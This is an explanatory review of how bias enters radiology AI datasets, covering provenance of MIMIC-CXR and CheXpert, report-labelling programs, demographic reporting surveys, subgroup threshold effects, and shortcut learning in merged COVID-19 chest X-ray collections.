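# Bias in radiology AI datasets and the reporting of training data

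## How a radiology dataset is made and where bias enters

Radiology AI models take a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or CT scan, and return a score for how likely it is to show a particular finding, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Developers set a model's parameters by fitting it to a dataset, a large collection of past images with a label attached to each, rather than writing the scoring rules by hand. Hospitals took those images to treat patients, so a dataset reflects which patients those hospitals saw, where they used each machine, and how their radiologists wrote reports.

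Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the population or task that its users assume it represents. A performance disparity is a difference in a model's measured performance between groups of patients, whatever the cause. Both are often called "bias", but dataset bias does not necessarily cause a performance disparity, and counting the patients in each group cannot show whether it does. To investigate, outsiders need the dataset's provenance, the record of where, when, how and from whom the images and labels came, and what people did to them afterwards.

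### From the referral to the archive

Suppose a doctor in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston orders a chest radiograph in 2014 for a sixty-year-old woman with a fever and a cough. Her image could well be in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest radiographs from 65,379 patients. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes in unusual detail how the collection was built.

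Selection bias can enter a radiology dataset before anyone opens a database, because not everyone with the same symptoms gets imaged. One person with a cough gets a radiograph, while another stays at home or sees a doctor who doesn't order one. If doctors order imaging more readily for some groups than for others, the archive under-counts the others, however carefully researchers sample from it later. The radiology resident Ali Tejani describes this pattern for white and non-white emergency patients in *Reducing the Risk of AI Bias Starts with Knowing Where to Look*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes selection that happens even before a patient reaches hospital. A person whose heart stops and who gets no help from bystanders may die before reaching a scanner, so any difference in who gets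 help becomes a difference in who has images.

Patients may be scanned at different stages of the same disease, which Jones and Glocker (2025) call a presentation disparity in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. In their example, ultrasound referral policies differ between locations, so doctors scan patients earlier in the disease in some places than in others. A prevalence disparity is a difference between groups in how common the disease is, which can result from unequal access to care.

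The hospital also has to share its data, which takes a digital archive, staff who can extract and clean the records, and money. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* that poorer settings may lack the infrastructure or funds, which shuts out whole populations. Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023) call the resulting tilt towards well-equipped, research-minded regions "activity bias" in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, which lists 29 potential sources of bias between data collection and deployment.

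A technologist chooses the view for each X-ray. A patient who can stand usually gets a posterior-anterior (PA) view, with the beam passing from back to front. A patient too ill to stand gets an anterior-posterior (AP) view, often from a portable machine at the bedside. About a third of the images in MIMIC-CXR come from portable AP examinations. The view therefore correlates with how sick the patient is, as do the breathing tubes and chest drains visible in the image. A model can score well by relying on these shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not signs of the disease. Detectors, exposure settings and image processing also leave traces that differ between hospitals. A dataset with only a few kinds of equipment has what Drukker and colleagues call acquisition bias.

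Using only a single view can introduce its own bias. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reasonably used only PA views when they compared datasets, to remove a known technical difference. But Drukker and colleagues give excluding portable radiographs as an example of exclusion bias, because the patients excluded with them are likely to be sicker than the rest.

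The image then goes to the hospital's picture archive as a DICOM file, a standard format that stores the picture with data about the patient and the machine. To build MIMIC-CXR, Johnson and colleagues pulled images from that archive in two steps. They searched for every patient who had a chest radiograph in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then took all the chest radiographs the hospital held for those patients from the same years. The dataset therefore includes radiographs taken outside the emergency department, but it doesn't represent the hospital's patients as a whole. It leaves out people who came only as outpatients, and it may include many images of someone who came in through the emergency department once and stayed for weeks. Rafferty and Rajan wrongly describe the collection as intensive-care data, which could mislead readers about the population it covers.

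Before release, the team had to remove anything that could identify a patient. They replaced the woman's name with a random number and shifted all her dates by the same amount, to some time after 2100. This preserved the order of her visits but not the season or the day of the week. Software searched the images for text and blacked out whatever might be a name or a date. Reviewers then checked 6,900 images and found no identifying information left, but they did find text naming the ward, such as "MICU" for medical intensive care, which is a possible shortcut for a model. The shifted dates alone don't show whether an image is from 2011 or 2016, which makes it harder to look for temporal bias, the mismatch that builds up as machines, treatments and diseases change.

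### From the report to the label

A radiologist read the woman's image at the time and dictated a report. With hundreds of thousands of images, hardly anyone goes back to label each one by eye; researchers run a program over the reports instead. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, built one such program for a dataset of 224,316 radiographs from Stanford Hospital, and researchers have since applied it to MIMIC-CXR. It works in three stages:

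1. It searches the summary section of the report for phrases that match a list of observations, such as edema or fracture.
2. It sorts each mention into positive, negative or uncertain by hand-written rules. The order of the rules matters. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" has to meet a rule for doubt before it meets the rule for negation, or it comes out as a plain no.
3. It combines the mentions. One positive mention makes the observation positive. Failing that, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and failing that, a negative mention makes it negative. With no mention at all, the entry stays blank.

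Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a MIMIC-CXR report on a lymphoma patient in which the radiologist found nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the program labelled the image as pneumonia. Errors are harder to see when a report leaves out a finding. Irvin and colleagues count every study in their training set as positive, uncertain or negative for each finding, so a finding that the report never mentions is counted as negative. If a radiologist leaves out an old rib fracture because it has no bearing on the patient's cough, the study is counted as negative for fracture.

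Researchers training a model can drop uncertain labels, count them all as positive, count them all as negative, or use a more elaborate method. Irvin and colleagues warn that dropping them can bias the model unless they are missing completely at random. Uncertain cases are unlikely to be random, and they can be numerous. Consolidation, a filling of the lung's air spaces, is labelled uncertain in 12.78% of CheXpert's training studies and positive in only 6.78%.

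Annotator bias comes from the training and habits of the people who label the data. Reference standard bias is broader and includes bias from the choice of reference standard, which is the diagnosis or label against which researchers judge a model's output. Drukker and colleagues prefer "reference standard" to "ground truth" because no label is completely certain. They describe a model that predicts admission to intensive care. If a hospital admits some groups less readily than others, the label reflects the hospital's decisions as well as the patients' illness, and a model that matches the label perfectly will repeat those decisions. Jones and Glocker call a difference in labelling quality between groups an annotation disparity, as when a program handles reports in one language better than in another.

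Teams then remove some images and patients from the dataset. Johnson and colleagues removed a small number of pelvic and abdominal films that were mixed in with the chest radiographs and did no other filtering, so images of badly positioned patients stayed in. Other teams removed much more. Alderman and colleagues mention curators who remove patients for fitting neither of two gender categories. Drukker and colleagues single out exclusions that depend on the outcome. If a team drops patients with a second illness only when they lack the disease under study, the second illness will predict the disease in the dataset.

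### Training, tuning and test data

What remains of the woman's record now goes into one of several portions of the dataset. *Training data* are the images and labels used to fit a model's parameters. They include any images used for pretraining, an earlier round of fitting on other material, often ordinary photographs. Pretraining gives developers a ready-made encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into numbers for a classifier to use. Drukker and colleagues describe a COVID-19 model that was trained first on photographs, then on two public chest X-ray collections, and then on one hospital's own images. Bias could have entered at any of these stages.

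*Tuning data* are images that developers use to choose settings or pick the final model. Machine-learning papers usually call them "validation data", which causes confusion because in medicine "validation" usually means testing a finished model. Irvin and colleagues follow the machine-learning usage, with a "validation set" of 200 studies for comparing ways of handling uncertain labels and a separate test set of 500. *Internal testing* uses images held out from the same source as the training data, and *external testing* uses images from a different source, such as another hospital.

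Training and test data have to be split by patient. MIMIC-CXR, for example, holds about three and a half studies per person. If a patient's first radiograph is in the training data and her second is in the test data, the model can score well on the second partly because it was trained on an image of the same ribs. *Bias in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* (Koçak et al., 2025) classes this as data leakage.

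### Sex, gender, race and ethnicity in hospital records

Researchers check for bias by comparing subgroups, which are sets of patients who share a recorded attribute such as sex, age band, or race or ethnicity. These comparisons depend on how the attribute was recorded. Sex in a hospital record is usually an administrative entry, male or female. Gender is how a person identifies, but many systems have a single field that staff use for both. Race and ethnicity are not biological measurements. The best entries are patients' own answers, chosen from a fixed list, and the worst are clerks' guesses. RSNA's *Radiologists Share Tips to Prevent AI Bias* advises against merging sex with gender or race with ethnicity.

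Lists of racial and ethnic categories differ between countries because each country drew up its own to fit its history and laws. American federal forms long asked about Hispanic origin separately from race, while the census in England asks for an "ethnic group" and offers choices such as Pakistani and Black Caribbean. Gichoya and colleagues note that some countries prohibit the collection of race or ethnicity, so missing data may reflect the law rather than carelessness. People recorded as "Asian" in Boston and in Birmingham, England, may not be similar. Yi, Bachina and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Evaluation of AI Algorithmic Biases in Radiology* that such conventions can reveal or mask a bias. For example, if a model finds 90% of cases in one group and 70% in an equally large group, combining the two as "other" gives a rate of 80% and hides the difference.

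### Biased, unrepresentative, undiverse

Jones and Glocker give dataset bias a narrower, mathematical form. Let *d* stand for the marks in an image that the disease causes, *g* for the features that carry information about the patient's group, and *y* for the label. The data are unbiased when

*p*(*y* | *d*) = *p*(*y* | *d*, *g*)

which means that anyone who already knew the marks of disease would gain nothing from the group features in predicting the label. Presentation, prevalence and annotation disparities can each break the equation. A model that fitted such data without error would reproduce the bias, and it would look faultless in internal testing, because the test labels lean the same way.

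The equation does not include the number of patients in each group, so a dataset with nine men for every woman can satisfy it and a dataset with equal numbers can fail it. A model trained on the unbalanced dataset might still do worse on women because it had too few examples of them, or it might do equally well if the disease looks the same in both sexes. A performance disparity also does not prove that the training data were at fault, since the finding may be harder to see in one group, or the test labels may be worse.

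Representativeness is how closely the patients in a dataset match a stated population in which the model is meant to be used. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) distinguish two meanings of "representative sample". A miniature has the same proportions as the population. Coverage, which they nickname Noah's Ark, requires only some members of every relevant group, in any proportions. A dataset with a hundred patients from each decade of life has good coverage of age but is not a miniature of an emergency department's patients. An accurate miniature of a small rural hospital's patients may contain almost no variety.

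"Diversity" generally means roughly the same as coverage, though *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that its definition varies between papers. Calling a dataset representative is meaningless without specifying the population it represents. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends that dataset makers specify this population and gives the example that data from the United States alone should not be used to generalize to Asia.

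### One threshold, two groups

A model gives each image a score, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, the score at or above which the model classifies an image as positive. Sensitivity is the share of images with a finding that the model classifies as positive. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of images without the finding that it classifies as positive. Both depend on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random image with the finding above a random image without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

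The counts below are invented. Each group has 100 images with the finding and 100 without.

| Score | Group A, finding | Group A, no finding | Group B, finding | Group B, no finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| **Positive at a threshold of 0.5** | **90** | **30** | **70** | **10** |

The model ranks images equally well in both groups. Each group has 10,000 possible pairs of one image with the finding and one without. The image with the finding scores higher in 7,700 pairs and ties in 1,800, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. But every score in group B is 0.2 lower. At the shared threshold, sensitivity is 90% in group A and 70% in group B, so the model misses three times as many cases in B. The false positive rate is 30% in A and 10% in B, so most false alarms occur in A.

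The threshold in this example is 0.5 because that gives an FPR of 20% over both groups together. Glocker and colleagues set their threshold the same way, according to the review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*. They summarized performance by Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus FPR. In this example J is 0.6 for both groups, so, like AUROC, it doesn't show the difference between them. The gap in sensitivity also depends on the threshold. It is 20 percentage points at 0.5, 70 at 0.7 and 10 at 0.3. A report that two groups differ, or that they don't, therefore means little unless it gives the threshold.

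### What a reporting guideline is

Readers can weigh any of this only if authors report it. The EQUATOR Network, which promotes good reporting of health research, defines a reporting guideline in *What is a reporting guideline?* as a checklist, flow diagram or structured text, developed by an explicit method, that guides authors in reporting a specific type of research. A guideline sets out what authors should state about what they did. It does not measure how well they did it, and Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, object to the common practice of using adherence as a quality score.

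Reviewers assess study quality with tools separate from reporting guidelines, such as QUADAS-2, which is used to rate the risk of bias in studies of diagnostic tests. *Following the science?*, a comparison of covid-19 papers with other research, used QUADAS-2 to assess risk of bias in test-accuracy studies and the STARD guideline to assess their reporting. Unlike guidelines and quality tools, the European Union's AI Act is legally binding. Article 10, as Koçak and colleagues summarize it, requires the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems to be relevant and representative for their intended use. A team that trained a model only on data from men could satisfy a reporting guideline by stating so plainly. A reviewer with a quality tool might still mark the study down, and under the Act a company that wanted to sell the model for use in women would have to justify its training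 data.

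## Surveys of datasets: who is in them and who is missing

To survey datasets, researchers list them, read whatever documentation each one has, and record which patients it describes. In 2023, Tripathi and colleagues reviewed public imaging datasets this way for the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*, examining demographic, geographic, genetic and disease representation. Most of the surveys below cover only demographics and geography. Surveys can include only information that was recorded, and chest radiographs rarely come with genetic data.

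### How surveyors find and count datasets

Which datasets a survey includes depends on where the researchers search. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Demographic Reporting in Publicly Available Chest Radiograph Data Sets*, searched sites where people post data, such as Radiopaedia, a reference site for radiology cases, and Kaggle, which hosts data-science competitions. They found 23 public chest radiograph datasets that had more than 100 images and were available on February 1, 2021. Laws, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity, inclusivity and traceability of mammography datasets*, started from published papers. They searched MEDLINE, an index of medical journals, and Google's dataset search for studies up to June 2024 that described developing AI and mentioned a breast-imaging dataset. This brought in private collections that no repository would list.

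*Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (2025) identified public datasets used in the 2023 and 2024 papers from one conference, Medical Imaging with Deep Learning, then searched the sources of those datasets for more. It also analyzed datasets without cancer patients separately, because most people with cancer are adults and a collection of tumor scans would include few children even if nobody had overlooked them.

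Searches of papers favor datasets that researchers already use, and searches of repositories miss those without a findable page. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging*, found 94 potentially open datasets of eye images and noted that many were hardly known. They worried that researchers would overuse the few well-known ones, whether or not those were representative.

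People surveying datasets have to decide what counts as "reported". A web page stating that 52% of a dataset's patients are women does report sex, but comparing a model's performance on women and men requires the patient's sex for each image. Yi, Kim and colleagues recorded the two kinds of reporting separately. Of their 23 datasets, 19 had demographics in some form and 17 had them for each image. Surveys also need a rule for deciding where patients came from. Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, examined which American states had supplied patients for training. They assigned a hospital's patients to the hospital's home state unless a study's paper described some other arrangement, and wrote to its authors when a case was unclear, according to Ridley in *AI training sets often aren't geographically diverse*.

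A survey's results also depend on what it counts. Laws and colleagues counted datasets and Kaushal and colleagues counted studies, so a dataset used in fifty studies would count once in the first survey and fifty times in the second. Neither method counts patients. In the percentages of datasets reported by Yi, Kim and colleagues, the smallest dataset, with 105 images, has the same weight as the largest, with 371,858.

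Surveys also go out of date because hospitals release new collections and add fields to old ones. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) proposes a living review that would keep tracking public imaging datasets after its first publication.

### Public chest radiograph datasets

Of the 23 chest radiograph datasets, 19 included patients' ages, 18 included sex, 2 (8.7%) included race or ethnicity, and 1 included insurance status. RSNA's 2025 press release on preventing AI bias gives the share with race or ethnicity as 17%, which contradicts the abstract of the original survey. The abstract implies that 4 of the 23 datasets (17%) had no demographics at all, so someone may have confused the two numbers.

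Yi, Kim and colleagues could readily get the sex balance for 13 of the datasets. Men made up 55.2% on average. Eight datasets over-represented men and five over-represented women, where "over-represented" means more than half of the dataset. This compares each dataset with an even split, not with the people who actually get chest radiographs. The share of men ranged from 47.8% to 69.7%, so even the dataset with the most women was only 52.2% female, and any serious imbalance under-represented women.

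Smaller collections may be worse documented. A chart in RSNA's press release, based on work by Garin and colleagues, covers imaging datasets on Kaggle. Most of the datasets reported no demographics, and all but one of the rest reported only age, sex or both.

Research on chest radiographs relies heavily on four large collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest. Each comes from a single hospital. Rafferty and Rajan report that ChestX-ray14 has 112,120 frontal images from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, and that PadChest has 160,868 images taken at San Juan Hospital in Spain between 2009 and 2017. Patients at the NIH Clinical Center come to take part in research, so their mix of illnesses is unlikely to match an ordinary hospital's. ChestX-ray14 probably includes children, because its age field has entries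 under 18, although Rafferty and Rajan state that it contains only adults.

| Dataset | Age | Sex | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | In a linked database | In a linked database | In a linked database |
| CheXpert | With the images | With the images | In a separate file |
| ChestX-ray14 | With the images | With the images | None |
| PadChest | With the images | With the images | None |

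To find the age, sex or race of a patient in MIMIC-CXR, a researcher has to look up the patient number in MIMIC-IV, a separate database of the same hospital's electronic records. MIMIC-IV records race in its admissions table, so a patient admitted four times can have four entries, which don't always agree. Stanford likewise released race and ethnicity for CheXpert's patients in a separate file. A surveyor who opened only the image downloads would therefore mark race as missing from both collections, even though it is available separately.

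Papers that use the data seldom discuss this at length. *AI alignment in medical imaging* (2026) describes both collections as radiographs paired with reports and patients' self-reported race. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, which tested a model on five public datasets, lists age and sex for all five but race only for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert.

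Both papers then exclude some patients. The study of five datasets drops every image with a missing age or sex and, in the two American collections, every image with a missing race. *AI alignment in medical imaging* keeps only patients recorded as Asian, Black or white, to balance its classes and stabilize training. These exclusions are sensible for the experiments, but they mean that the patients analyzed differ somewhat from those in the full dataset. Hospital staff may be more likely to leave race blank for someone who arrives unconscious or speaks no English, so dropping records without it may remove more of these patients.

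Even the plain fields, age and sex, can explain a good deal. Datasets differ in label prevalence, the share of images with a given finding, and it is tempting to blame the labelling program or the hospital. Badawy, Elhariry and colleagues (2025), in *Apples-to-Apples*, checked how much of the difference between ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert comes from the patients' ages and sexes. They used standardization, which works out the prevalence in each age and sex band and then averages the bands with the same weights for both datasets:

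standardized prevalence = Σ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the prevalence in band *k* of a dataset, and *w*ₖ is that band's share of a common reference population. In an invented example with two age bands, 10% of patients under 60 and 30% of older patients in dataset A have fluid around the lung. In dataset B, the figures are 16% and 36%. Half of A's patients are 60 or over, compared with 70% of B's. The crude prevalence is 20% in A and 30% in B, a difference of 10 points. If both datasets had equal numbers of younger and older patients, A's prevalence would stay at 20% and B's would fall to 26%. Age therefore accounts for 4 of the 10 points.

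Age and sex explained about 25% to 40% of the crude differences across the labels that Badawy and colleagues examined. They call this a large proportion, and it is large for a correction that takes a few lines of code. The remaining 60% to 75% or so has other causes, which could include how ill the patients were, why their doctors ordered the radiograph, and how each team turned reports into labels.

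### Mammography

Laws and colleagues found 254 mammography datasets in the literature. Of these, 190 were private, 36 had barriers that prevented access, and 28 were accessible. Race or ethnicity was available for 32 of the 254 (12%) and a female/male category for 76 (30%). Only one dataset's documentation made clear whether "female" and "male" meant sex or gender.

In a 2025 corrigendum, the same team corrected its entry for one dataset, "Mammogram Mastery". The correction adds one dataset to each of the counts for race or ethnicity, sex or gender, consent, and origin in a screening program, which makes no practical difference. The corrected counts are 33 of 254 (13%) for race or ethnicity and 77 of 254 (30%) for sex or gender, though the abstract may still give the original numbers.

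The low figure for sex is less surprising because nearly everyone who has a mammogram is a woman, so the makers of a mammography dataset may not think to mention it. But men also get breast cancer, and if sex isn't reported, a reader can't tell whether the dataset includes any. Leaving out race and ethnicity is harder to excuse this way. However, three quarters of the datasets were private, and for those the surveyors had to rely on what the developers had published. The 12% therefore measures what outsiders can find out, and some of the hospitals surely know more about their patients than their papers disclose.

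For *Global disparities in artificial intelligence-based mammogram interpretation for breast cancer*, Miyawaki, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) searched two medical indexes for papers from 2017, 2018, 2022 and 2023 that used mammograms to train or test AI for detecting breast cancer, and kept 264 of 5,774. Between 0 and 25% of the studies reported race or ethnicity, and in those that did, most patients were white. Nearly all the patients came from high-income countries, and no study had patients from a low-income one. The researchers who ran the studies also worked mostly in high-income regions. The abstract reports growth from 28 studies in 2017–2018 to 115 in 2022–2023, which adds up to 143 studies, not 264. The finding about low-income countries doesn't depend on that total.

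*A systematic literature review on mammography deep learning* (2025) reports that over 80% of the research in its field used "Caucasian datasets". That figure is hard to reconcile with the survey by Laws and colleagues, in which only about one dataset in eight came with race or ethnicity. A reviewer who classifies the rest by race probably has to guess from the country each dataset came from. Such a guess might be tolerable for a screening program in rural Finland, but it would be poor for a hospital in London or Atlanta.

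Emory University's mammography dataset, from Atlanta, is an example of fuller documentation. Emory built it because African American and other minority patients were scarce in existing datasets. According to RSNA's dataset atlas (2022), it covers women aged 18 or over who had a mammogram between January 2013 and December 2020 at one of four hospitals: two community hospitals, a large inner-city hospital and a private academic one. About 20% of the lesions are ambiguous, according to the same entry, because software couldn't link the marked regions to the right finding in patients who had several.

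Such public collections may matter less to developers than they once did. *Mammography datasets and artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection* (2026) finds that most of the recent studies it reviewed used private or institutional data. It suggests that large clinical datasets generally have more diverse patients and better annotations than the public benchmarks. If this is true, surveys of public data make the field look worse than it is, but outsiders cannot check the claim.

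### Where the patients live

Kaushal and colleagues reviewed papers from 2015 to 2019 in which a deep-learning model, trained on at least one group of American patients, performed a diagnostic task against or alongside doctors. They found 74 papers, 35 in radiology and the rest in fields such as eye disease and dermatology. They could trace at least one group of patients to a US state in 56 papers.

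California appeared in 22 of the 56 studies, Massachusetts in 15, New York in 14, Pennsylvania in 5 and Texas in 1. Thirty-four states, including Florida, appeared in none. Forty of the studies (71%) used patients from at least one of the top three states, and Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020) reports that about 60% used patients only from those three. About a fifth of Americans live in those states, so the studies overrepresented them.

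The survey's summary states that the vast majority of the health data used to build AI came from three states, which is a stronger claim than its results support. The survey counted studies, not patients or images, and the 40 studies that used data from those states are 54% of the full 74. Another 18 used data that crossed state lines or had no clear location. These included large NIH studies and industry trials, which may well have enrolled patients in some of the 34 "missing" states. The survey is also dated, since it covers models published before 2020, and it includes only studies that compared a model with doctors or combined the two.

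The pattern between countries is similar, though the ranking varies. Health Imaging's *Lack of diverse datasets in AI research puts patients at risk* reports on a review of 7,314 clinical AI studies, in which 40.8% of the datasets came from the United States and 13.7% from China. In *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (2025), a review of 390 clinical AI studies, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong together supplied 32% of the models and the United States 18%. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (2026) also puts China first, with 47 of 164 studies, compared with 31 from the United States. It covers patients in studies of AI in clinical use, who may differ from the patients in the training data. It found no patients from low-income countries, and the samples from China and the United States came mostly from affluent regions or cities.

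*A survey of publicly available MRI datasets*, by Dishner, McRae-Posani and colleagues, reviewed magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) collections that researchers might use for AI. It covered 110 datasets, none from a low- or middle-income country, according to *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (Rana, Bhagat and colleagues, 2026). More than four fifths of the world's people live in such countries, which include China, India and Brazil. The gap may have begun to close since then. Rana and colleagues describe an Indian program, MIDAS, that grades datasets for quality and representativeness before releasing them. Its first two releases, in October 2024 and March 2025, were small collections of oral and dural lesions with fields for age, gender and ethnicity.

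### Missing fields and missing people

A dataset that doesn't record race may still include patients of every race. *Disparities in the Demographic Composition of The Cancer Imaging Archive* reports that fewer than half of the studies in the archive, the largest public repository of cancer images, include any demographic information. Fewer than a third include race, and fewer than a quarter include ethnicity. Yet the NIH funded many of these studies, and it requires the researchers it funds to report their participants' race, ethnicity and sex. The NIH may therefore have demographic information that was never released with the images.

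Reporting of ethnicity also varies by country. A table in *Gender and racial bias unveiled* lists 61 of 396 models worldwide as having ethnicity data, though the text gives the number of studies as 390. Of the 70 American models, 39 (56%) had ethnicity data. Subtracting these leaves 22 of 326 (7%) for the rest of the world. The gap is far smaller for gender, at 77% in the United States and 67% elsewhere. Researchers outside the United States evidently do record facts about their patients, but often not race or ethnicity, which the law in some countries forbids them to record. The absence of race from PadChest may therefore reflect Spanish record-keeping more than the makeup of its patients.

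Some surveys rate datasets for bias instead of counting the fields they report, which makes missing information hard to handle. *State of abdominal CT datasets* (2026) grades datasets with at least 100 cases on seven kinds of bias and finds racial bias in 52% of them. Raters must grade even a dataset with no race field, so whichever grade they choose, the percentage partly reflects documentation. The review's figures are also inconsistent. The text gives the total as 22 datasets but equates 9 datasets with 47%, which fits a total of 19. It reports labelling bias in 5.3% of datasets, or one out of 19, although its table rates at least two as high-risk for labelling.

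RSNA's press release describes a way to handle datasets that lack demographic records. Researchers can train a model to predict patients' recorded demographics from their images, then use its predictions in place of the missing records. This could give a rough estimate of a dataset's make-up. However, the model needs training images labelled with race, and few datasets have any. A model trained on patients from Boston or Stanford may also do badly on patients from elsewhere, whose numbers researchers would most like to know.

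### Choosing a population to compare with

Judging whether a dataset is representative requires a reference population as well as demographic data. The study of The Cancer Imaging Archive compared the archive's patients with people with cancer in the United States. The archive's patients were younger and more often female, and Black, American Indian and Alaska Native, and Hispanic patients were under-represented in the vast majority of studies. Because the reference population is stated, readers can assess whether each difference is a flaw. The higher proportion of women would not be a flaw if the archive holds a lot of breast imaging, but the shortage of Black and Hispanic patients is harder to explain by the type of imaging. Both findings come only from the minority of studies that recorded the relevant field, and those studies may not resemble the others.

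Researchers sometimes reduce such a comparison to one number. A common choice is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the make-up of the dataset, *P*, and that of the target population, *Q*:

distance = √[*H*(*M*) − ½*H*(*P*) − ½*H*(*Q*)]

*M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and *H* is entropy in bits, a measure of how evenly a set of shares is spread. The distance is 0 when the two make-ups are identical and 1 when they have no group in common. Suppose 60% of a dataset's patients are male. Its distance from a population split evenly between the sexes is about 0.09. If 60% of people with the disease being studied are also male, the same dataset's distance from that patient population is 0. The formula also doesn't account for how much each difference matters to a model's intended use. A shortage of children may matter a great deal for a model that reads growing skeletons, but hardly at all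 for one used only on adults.

Yi, Kim and colleagues; Laws and colleagues; Miyawaki and colleagues; and Kaushal and colleagues examined datasets and papers but did not test a model on any group of patients. Kaushal and colleagues warn that algorithms trained mainly on patients from three states may not suit people elsewhere, because of differences in factors such as diet, weather and exposure to chemicals. This hypothesis is plausible, but Stanford HAI acknowledges that the research didn't reveal bad outcomes from such models, and it quotes Altman as wanting to know whether the biases justify considerable investments to remove them. Yi, Kim and colleagues recommend that dataset makers balance their patients by sex and race where possible. Their counts show that few dataset makers could demonstrate racial balance, but not whether a model trained on a balanced set would miss fewer cases in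 women or in Black patients.

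## Datasets whose origins were lost

When a dataset lacks information about its patients, the hospital that took the images can sometimes supply it. The information is much harder to recover once somebody has cropped an image out of a journal article, mixed it with images from elsewhere and posted them all under a new name. The best-documented examples involve COVID-19, because in early 2020 many teams wanted chest images of the disease and hospitals had barely begun to collect them.

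### How people built the COVID-19 collections

Cohen, Morrison and Dao started a public collection of radiographs on the code-sharing site GitHub, taking the images from figures in scientific publications and from other web pages. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) obtained 408 radiographs from 262 patients from this collection for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Teams training a model on these images also needed images of people without COVID-19, which they usually took from an older and much larger dataset.

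What happened to such images afterwards is a main subject of *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020), a review of COVID-19 models for chest radiographs and CT scans. Pieced together from the faults it describes, the sequence went roughly like this:

1. A contributor uploads an image. Many repositories accepted images from anyone, with no assurance that the patient had COVID-19. Most files were compressed copies in formats such as JPEG, without the data about the machine that a DICOM file carries.
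2. Somebody else combines the COVID-19 images with images of healthy people, or of people with other kinds of pneumonia, from a different source.
3. Another person merges several of these mixtures and gives the result a new name. Roberts and colleagues call the product a "Frankenstein dataset".
4. A developer downloads two datasets with different names, trains a model on one and tests it on the other, or downloads a merged dataset and splits it at random.

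The people who merged Cohen's dataset with two others did not realize that one of those two already contained the other. Such duplication can put the same images in both the training and test data. In an invented example, collection A has 100 images, and collection B has the same 100 under new file names, plus 50 more. Someone merges them into a dataset of 250 files, and a developer sets aside 50 at random for testing. Four fifths of the files have a duplicate, and a test file's duplicate has about a four in five chance of being in the training data, so on average about 32 of the 50 test images are also training images. Comparing file names would not reveal the overlap, and splitting by patient would not prevent it, because the merged dataset has no patient numbers that link the duplicates.

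Something similar happened in at least one real study, which trained a model on Cohen's collection and a pneumonia dataset by Kermany and colleagues, then reported an external test on a third dataset that already contained both. Roberts and colleagues examined 61 papers in detail, and this study was one of the 13 that appeared to include an external test.

### Children as the comparison group

Of the 61 papers, 16 used the Kermany dataset as a comparison group for COVID-19 patients. The Kermany patients were children aged one to five, while most of the COVID-19 patients were adults. Few of the 16 papers mentioned the children's ages, and many wrongly credited the images to "Mooney", the name attached to a copy on Kaggle.

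A child's chest looks different from an adult's on a radiograph, with or without pneumonia. If every COVID-19 image in a dataset shows an adult and every other image shows a small child, a model can get a perfect score by telling adults from children. Internal testing won't expose the fault, because the test images have the same age difference. On an adult ward, a model that relied only on this shortcut would classify every patient as positive for COVID-19.

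Sources differ in more than age. In an experiment that Roberts and colleagues describe, Maguolo and Nanni removed the lungs from the images. Their models could still identify which dataset an image came from, with AUROCs between 0.92 and nearly 1, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68 from images that no longer showed any pneumonia. The problem also affects datasets that weren't assembled in a hurry. Rafferty and Rajan trained a model that could tell MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest apart almost perfectly. Each of those datasets contains both sick and healthy patients, so knowing the source doesn't give away the diagnosis, but it can when someone takes all the sick patients from one dataset and all the healthy ones from another.

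### Testing the models at other hospitals

DeGrave and colleagues measured the effect of combining sources in this way. They built models like those in recent publications and trained them on Cohen's COVID-19 images, with ChestX-ray14 images as the negatives. The models did very well on new images from the same two sources, but lost half their predictive performance on radiographs from the Valencia region of Spain, where the positives came from BIMCV-COVID-19+ and the negatives from PadChest. On the AUROC scale, where 0.5 is chance, that would mean a fall from close to 1 to about 0.75.

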